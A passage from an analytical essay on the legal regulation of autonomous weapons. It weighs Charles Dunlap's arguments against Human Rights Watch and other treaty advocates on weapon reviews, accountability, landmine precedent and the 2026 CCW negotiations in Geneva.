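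More than 170 states belong to Additional Protocol I, but fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. Buchan (2026) takes the second figure from a 2019 article, so it may be out of date. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has published the same estimate from its researcher Vincent Boulanin, who said the shortage of reviews undermines international control of increasingly autonomous technology. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) described the procedures of nine states: Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. The compendium relies on replies to a questionnaire, so the absence of Russia and China is weak evidence that they do not review weapons.

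The low count is a serious problem for Dunlap, but it does not obviously favour a ban. A government that ignores a duty to review weapons might also ignore a prohibition. Still, outsiders can see whether a state has signed a ban, but they usually cannot see whether it has reviewed a particular drone, or how well, because states tend to keep reviews secret for national security reasons. Buchan says this secrecy raises doubts about whether states carry out reviews rigorously, or at all. France has proposed that governments exchange information about their procedures and agree on best practices, which would help states that want to do better but would not reveal a bad review.

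Software also changes after review. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, while Buchan thinks the law requires a new review only after a material change. His test works fairly well for manufacturers' updates, because somebody knows what changed and can assess whether it matters, but it works badly for a weapon that keeps learning in the field, where a change may come to light only when the weapon does something unexpected. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws on reviews of evolving cyber weapons for guidance on when a learning system should be reviewed again. A simpler remedy is to switch off learning before launch, so that the army fields the same version it tested. This would remove much of the difficulty, but the weapon would adapt more slowly to enemy tricks.

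### The accountability gap

Even a careful review will miss something, which raises the question of who is responsible for the resulting deaths. Like *Losing Humanity*, *Mind the Gap* (2015) was written by Human Rights Watch with Harvard's human rights clinic. It argues that in most cases no individual would be held responsible. A crime generally requires both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind. A machine can kill a civilian but can't form an intention, and punishing it would be meaningless.

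Commanders and operators could be directly responsible if they launched an autonomous weapon to commit a crime. Otherwise, Human Rights Watch argues, they would probably escape direct responsibility because they would not have foreseen what an independent machine would do. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are also guilty if they knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. But if the machine cannot commit a crime, the commander has no subordinate's crime to prevent. The commander may also lack the technical knowledge to predict the attack or the time to stop it.

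Programmers and manufacturers would rarely intend or foresee a particular unlawful killing. Victims might sue instead, but American law makes that very difficult. The US military is immune from suits over its wartime combat activities and its policy decisions, which would probably include its choice of weapons. Its contractors are immune if they built the weapon to government specifications without deliberately misleading the military. This weakens Dunlap's suggestion that plaintiffs' lawyers could push industry to test learning systems properly, because that pressure would fall on the makers of civilian products and hardly at all on arms manufacturers.

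Human Rights Watch concedes that it would be relatively easy to hold the state that used the weapon responsible, but it does not think this is enough. It wants punishment that deters individuals and shows victims that someone has answered for the harm. It rejects no-fault compensation for the same reason.

Dunlap's *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) is a direct critique of *Mind the Gap*, in which Human Rights Watch complained that neither criminal nor civil law "guarantees adequate accountability". Dunlap answers that nobody can guarantee accountability, that the law has sufficient tools to impose it when appropriate, and that the rules for other weapons also apply to autonomous ones. Summarizing the article on Lawfire in 2018, he added that a weapon can be lawful under Article 36 even if no individual could be prosecuted for what it does. Whoever activates the weapon must understand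 it reasonably well and have reasonable grounds to expect it to comply with the law of war in the circumstances.

Dunlap's point about Article 36 is correct, but it rebuts a claim that Human Rights Watch does not need to make. Someone who proposes a new treaty can accept that the weapons are lawful today and argue that this is the problem. Dunlap's rule about activation matters more, because it shifts attention from the machine's state of mind to the decision to launch it. Schmitt had made a similar argument in 2013, writing that an operator commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack by sending a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into a place where the two are mixed.

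The difficult cases involve commanders who take a bad risk without wanting to kill civilians or knowing that they will. Jens David Ohlin, a Cornell law professor whose article Dunlap praises on Lawfire, predicted that many prosecutions over autonomous weapons would depend on recklessness, and said that international criminal law has struggled to develop a coherent way of dealing with it. Dunlap replies by citing the "reasonable military commander" standard and the Yugoslavia tribunal's similar test from the *Galić* case. He argues that an attacker who acts unreasonably and causes excessive civilian casualties may be criminally culpable, and that this may "mitigate if not obviate" Ohlin's concern.

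The test reduces the concern but does not remove it. It helps to decide whether an attack was disproportionate, but a conviction for a war crime also depends on what the attacker knew. *Mind the Gap* notes that the grave breach states must prosecute is launching an attack "with the knowledge it would be disproportionate". A commander who should have known this but didn't may have broken the law of war without committing that crime. National military law can cover some of these cases. American service members, for example, can be convicted of negligent dereliction of duty, though that is a minor charge even when the attack has killed a family.

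Rebecca Crootof debated Dunlap at Yale the week of the Brookings event. By Dunlap's account, she wanted norms for testing autonomous weapons and for a state's responsibility when such a weapon causes unintended and unexpected harm, and they agreed on much. Dunlap said at Brookings that the doctrine of state responsibility might need to be "tweaked". It probably would, because a state is ordinarily responsible for wrongful acts, and an accident nobody could reasonably have foreseen may not be one.

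### A drone in the snow

Suppose an army develops a drone that finds and attacks armoured vehicles. It passes 3,000 trials, all on ground without snow, and the reviewers approve it for open country. A commander later launches it over a snow-covered valley, where it mistakes a tractor with a covered trailer for a mobile gun and kills six civilians.

If nobody told the commander that the drone had not been tested in snow, Human Rights Watch would say that no individual would be held responsible, and in a criminal court that is probably right. Dunlap would largely agree about the commander, who had reason to trust an approved weapon. He would look to the state for accountability, and Crootof's approach would focus on the state's responsibility for unexpected harm. One might also blame the officials who approved the drone without a winter test, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove they knew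 it would kill civilians.

Suppose the file said "not tested in snow", and the commander read this and launched anyway. By Dunlap's standard, the commander acted unreasonably and should be held responsible. This is also the kind of case that concerns Ohlin, because an international court might find recklessness but not the knowledge that the crime requires. Schmitt would also ask whether a surveillance drone was available to check the valley first. If one was, the commander may have broken the duty to take feasible precautions, whether or not that amounted to a crime.

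If the commander sees the footage and sends the same drone over the same valley the next day, the gap largely closes, because the commander now knows what the weapon does in snow. The *Galić* court held that certain apparently disproportionate attacks may justify inferring that civilians were the real target, and a prosecutor could try to draw that inference here.

The accountability gap is therefore real but narrower than *Mind the Gap* suggests. It consists mainly of accidents that nobody foresaw and risks that someone took carelessly. Neither is unique to autonomous weapons, since soldiers also kill civilians by honest mistake and missiles go astray, often without anyone going to prison. Autonomy could still widen the gap. When a soldier picks the wrong target, a court can ask what he or she saw and believed. With the drone, the best evidence is the record of the army's tests and of what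 the army told the commander, and armies usually keep such records secret.

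## Rival states, restraint and the Geneva talks

Dunlap's other objections concern the enemy. He argues that a ban would restrain only the states that obey it, that the speed of future wars makes autonomous weapons inevitable, and that a country that holds back may get its own people killed. He tends to combine these claims, but they need different evidence and are hard to reconcile. If no army can resist the advantage these weapons bring, law-abiding armies won't resist it either, and a ban wouldn't restrain them.

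### Who would obey a ban?

In his 2015 essay for Just Security, Dunlap warned that badly founded prohibitions could "promote the nefarious interests" of people who would never respect the law of war. He also wrote that more law would mostly disarm the parties who would have used a technique properly, but that remark was about cyber weapons. In 2018 he applied the same worry to autonomous weapons, citing Russia and China. Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, had just said that in a future war Russia would immediately destroy the enemy's economic and government facilities, many of which the law protects. China had not accepted that the law of war applies to cyber operations. In *Autonomous weapons and the law*, Dunlap added that too many governments would like to believe the law has a gap here, so it was a bad time to tell them existing law cannot cope.

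The Russian example counts against relying on the existing law of war, as Dunlap wants to do, as well as against a ban, because a general who plans to ignore distinction is ignoring that law too. Dunlap could answer that an army gives up less by obeying the existing law, which forbids bad attacks but leaves useful weapons alone. That difference is real, but his objection then depends on how useful the weapons are, and not on Russian lawlessness alone. The Chinese example is weaker. O'Connell told Dunlap at Brookings that China was "absolutely right", because she regards cyberspace as a place for communication and commerce that peacetime law should govern.

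Dunlap used the submarine as his historical example. He said that governments tried to write a specific law limiting submarines when they were new, and found in wartime that it would not work. He did not name the rules. The best known are in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, and states reaffirmed them in 1936. They required a submarine to put a merchant ship's passengers and crew in a place of safety before sinking the ship, unless it resisted or refused to stop. Submarines could seldom do this because they were cramped and vulnerable on the surface, and in the Second World War both Germany and the United States sank merchant ships without warning. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules but did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed that the United States did the same in the Pacific.

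The rules did fail, but they held submarines to the law that already bound surface ships, hardly creating a special regime for a new technology. Dunlap recommends the same approach for autonomous weapons. The more likely lesson is that navies will drop any rule, old or new, that makes an important weapon nearly useless.

A treaty also need not require any state to disarm alone. States can agree that it will take effect only after certain powers have joined. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires 44 listed states to ratify it, and it is still not in force because some have not. Such a condition protects law-abiding states, but it also lets any one of the listed states block the treaty. Alternatively, states can make the ban reciprocal. Many governments joined the 1925 protocol against poison gas while reserving the right to reply in kind if an enemy used gas first. An army that wanted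 to keep this option for autonomous weapons would have to build and test them, so the ban could cover use but not development. In 2018, China leaned towards banning only use, according to campaigners cited in PTV News' *Call growing for treaty to ban killer robots*.

Neither arrangement deals with cheating. A remotely piloted drone and one that picks its own targets can be the same aircraft with different software, and an inspector could not tell them apart by looking. Dunlap's objection would be stronger if he had based it on this problem.

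O'Connell replied that norms also influence states that never sign a treaty. Her best evidence was the United States, which does not belong to the International Criminal Court but had persuaded the court's members to adopt a diluted crime of aggression. It did so, she said, because it fears that "these norms escape". This is only one example from an opponent of American policy, but governments do not usually try to weaken rules they expect to have no effect.

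### The landmine record

Dunlap's boldest claim about compliance is that neither the Ottawa Convention nor any other treaty "has even slightly diminished the use of mine-like weapons". He cited as evidence the improvised bombs that had killed more than 2,500 Americans.

Those bombs are a poor test because insurgents planted them, and insurgents cannot join a treaty. Someone watching the road often detonated them, and the convention covers only devices that go off when a person comes near or touches them. For ordinary antipersonnel mines, the claim is almost certainly false. More than 160 states joined the convention and have destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines. The United States never joined, but it has made almost no use of antipersonnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War.

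Casualty figures are less clear. The Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by campaigners for the ban, recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013. Its count includes improvised mines and unexploded shells. The figure then rose with new wars, and was around 6,000 a year in 2023 and 2024. Clearance work and the end of old wars must account for some of the earlier fall, so it can't all be credited to the treaty.

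Since 2025 Dunlap has had much better evidence. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all decided to leave the convention because they feared Russia, which never joined and has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. This is the disadvantage he described. Members can reduce it by leaving on six months' notice, but if a member is at war when the six months are up, its withdrawal takes effect only when the war ends, so a state that waits until it is invaded to give notice is too late. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay in.

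The mine ban seems to have changed the behaviour of most states that joined and at least one that did not, until some members faced a dangerous neighbour that was not bound by it. A treaty banning autonomous weapons would probably be harder to sustain, because armies expect more from these weapons than they did from antipersonnel mines.

### Does speed make the weapons inevitable?

Dunlap takes his argument for inevitability from the retired Marine general John Allen and his co-author Amir Husain, who foresee what they call hyperwar. Human commanders think slowly and can make only so many decisions before they need rest. Software has none of these limits, and an army can copy it onto cheap hardware to make an almost unlimited number of decisions at once. Dunlap thinks this advantage "will prove irresistible to militaries around the globe". He also cites James Miller, a former under secretary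 of defense for policy, who suggested that an adversary might delegate decisions to machines in advance, in case an attack knocked out its command posts.

The argument is strongest where seconds matter, as when a swarm of missiles approaches a ship. It is much weaker for a drone that circles for hours looking for individual soldiers, because the main attraction of autonomy there is resistance to jamming, which has little to do with speed. Some autonomy may well be inevitable, but that doesn't make every kind inevitable, and a treaty could allow a ship's defensive gun while forbidding the circling drone.

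Wide adoption would not make law pointless either. Suppose each of two rivals is better off with fast autonomous weapons whatever the other does. Both will build them and neither will end up faster than the other, but both will risk their machines turning a small clash into a battle before any commander understands what has happened. Each would have been safer if neither had built them. The open letter from robotics and AI companies that O'Connell cited asked states to prevent such an arms race. Dunlap is right that no army gains by stopping alone in this race, but that is a reason to want an agreement, provided each side can check that the other is complying. The difficulty of checking is a better argument against a treaty than the claim that these weapons are inevitable.

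### The cost of holding back

Dunlap uses the phrase "the moral hazard of inaction" to mean that leaving a technology unused does not by itself keep innocent people safe. At Brookings, he asked his audience to imagine having a daughter in the Army who died doing something a machine could have done as effectively, safely and ethically. He then asked them to imagine that an enemy autonomous system had killed her because it reacted faster than she could, and that another weapon could have defended her.

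A remotely operated robot would also have spared the soldier whose job a machine could do, unless the enemy jammed it. A soldier facing a faster machine is harder to protect this way, because any human operator may be too slow to save her. O'Connell's answer was to spend the money on defences and send troops into fewer wars. Dunlap called the division between offence and defence "a false dichotomy", saying that the Pope's Swiss Guards carry the same submachine gun as special forces around the world.

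Dunlap is right about submachine guns, but negotiators can instead base a ban on what a weapon targets. A system that fires only at missiles and drones could protect the soldier in his example without targeting people, and a treaty that exempted such systems would address most of that case. The exemption would not help if soldiers could stop the enemy's drones only by attacking the people launching them, and had to do so just as fast.

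Dunlap's general point that restraint can lead to deaths is correct, but we would need the missing error rates to know whether it leads to more deaths than using autonomous weapons does.

### Twelve years of talks

The members of the CCW began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and handed the subject to the GGE in 2017. In April 2018 O'Connell predicted that the members' meeting that November would produce "a tangible legal development". She expected a protocol like the one on blinding lasers, or at least a declaration introducing the idea of meaningful human control, because popular opposition to unregulated development was so strong. Dunlap, writing days later about the April session, did not expect a substantive agreement that included "the major warfighting states", either then or in the near future, because he doubted that the technology was advanced enough or well enough understood.

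Dunlap was right that the talks would not produce an accord. In November 2018 the members agreed only to keep talking, and in 2019 they endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles. Among other things, the principles state that the law of war applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Dunlap would have had little trouble accepting either point. His reason for expecting no accord looks weaker now, because there is still none even though the technology has advanced a great deal and armies have used it.

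In 2023 the members told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The Dutch chair drafted the elements and revised them from session to session. By September 2025, 42 states considered the draft a good enough basis to start negotiations, and the GGE adopted a final version on 4 September 2026.

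*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, gives the fullest account of that text. The elements describe a weapon that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, but exclude cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. Under these elements, states should keep such weapons under a responsible human chain of command, suitably limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against people trusting the machine too much. The Red Cross complained that the GGE had mostly restated general principles and had agreed on no prohibitions. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but is not in the final text.

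### The 2026 review conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed taking until 2028. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could revise such a document more easily as technology changed, that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. This position is very close to Dunlap's, including his snapshot argument.

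In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the conference gradually weakened Schialer's proposal. His publisher, Lex International, favours a treaty, but his account is detailed and agrees with the Japanese report on the outcome. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but by 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November the draft provided only for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and left its legal force open. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and by 3:30 a.m. the draft contained neither. The members agreed on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

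Under this mandate the GGE will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the members' meeting in 2028. It must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. Under the old mandate it had to produce only elements of an instrument, so there has been some progress. But the GGE adopts its report by consensus too, so any government that opposes a protocol can block the recommendation.

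Press accounts described this result as anything from progress to collapse. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, quotes the foreign ministry of Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, as calling the mandate "a significant step forward". The headline of RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Genève* (2026) described the talks as ending without an agreement, which is wrong because the members adopted a mandate. The headline of CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) is too hopeful, because the members set a date for a report but did not commit to any regulation. The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity, which is fair if one wanted a treaty.

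### Who wants a treaty?

Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That is far more than the 22 governments O'Connell could cite in April 2018, though those had backed an outright ban. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding commitment. Lex International also listed India among the main opponents of negotiations, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

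The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes look much more lopsided. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed a resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the resolution asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. An "instrument" may or may not be binding, so the vote doesn't show that 163 states want a treaty.

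The committee has passed a resolution on the subject every year since 2023, with 164, 161, 156 and now 163 votes in favour. Support has hardly grown, though the request has become more demanding. The first resolution led to a report by the secretary-general, while the latest asked for negotiations. The opposition has changed more. In 2023 the United States voted in favour, and Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, as Computer Weekly reported.

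Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Supporters of the landmine ban did that in the 1990s, after the CCW had restricted mines without banning them. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be stronger, because no opponent could veto it, but the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out. It would then restrain only the states willing to sign it, and Dunlap objects to treaties of that kind.

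### What Dunlap could accept

The demand has also changed since Human Rights Watch called for a total ban in 2012. Stop Killer Robots now supports a "two-tier approach", in which a treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Red Cross wants to prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot predict and weapons that target people, and to restrict all others. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that most of the states calling for a treaty at a UN meeting in May 2025 wanted a strict prohibition on unpredictable systems.

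Dunlap should find the substance of that prohibition easy to accept, because his own standard already keeps unreliable weapons out of service. His snapshot argument also largely doesn't apply, because the rule forbids a defect rather than a technology. If engineers made a learning weapon predictable, it would become lawful without an amendment to the treaty. He would still object to the form, since he wanted testing norms rather than a treaty. Under a treaty, an army that fielded an unpredictable weapon would be in violation, while under testing norms it would only fall short of good practice.

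Dunlap could also accept some version of human control, depending on what it requires. O'Connell described "light" and "heavy" versions at Brookings. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, a co-founder of the campaign, wants a commander to be fully aware of the particular attack, able to notice unexpected changes and call it off, and to have time to deliberate. The Phalanx leaves no time to deliberate. O'Connell once argued that a human must always be able to abort an attack before impact, but then realized that this would affect Israel's Iron Dome missile defence. The GGE's 2026 text, which calls for the power to stop a weapon only where feasible, is much closer to the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Dunlap could probably accept it.

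Dunlap could not accept a ban on weapons that target people. If a machine ever distinguished soldiers from civilians better than an infantryman does, such a ban would cost civilian lives, and his argument about dated technology would apply to it. Some supporters of the ban would keep it even then. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom O'Connell quoted, thinks the deeper issue is whether using these weapons is compatible with respect for the humanity of our enemies, and better sensors would not settle that. Dunlap replied at Brookings that every use of force raises a moral issue. That is true, but it doesn't answer Sparrow, who is asking whether it matters morally that a machine makes the choice to kill.
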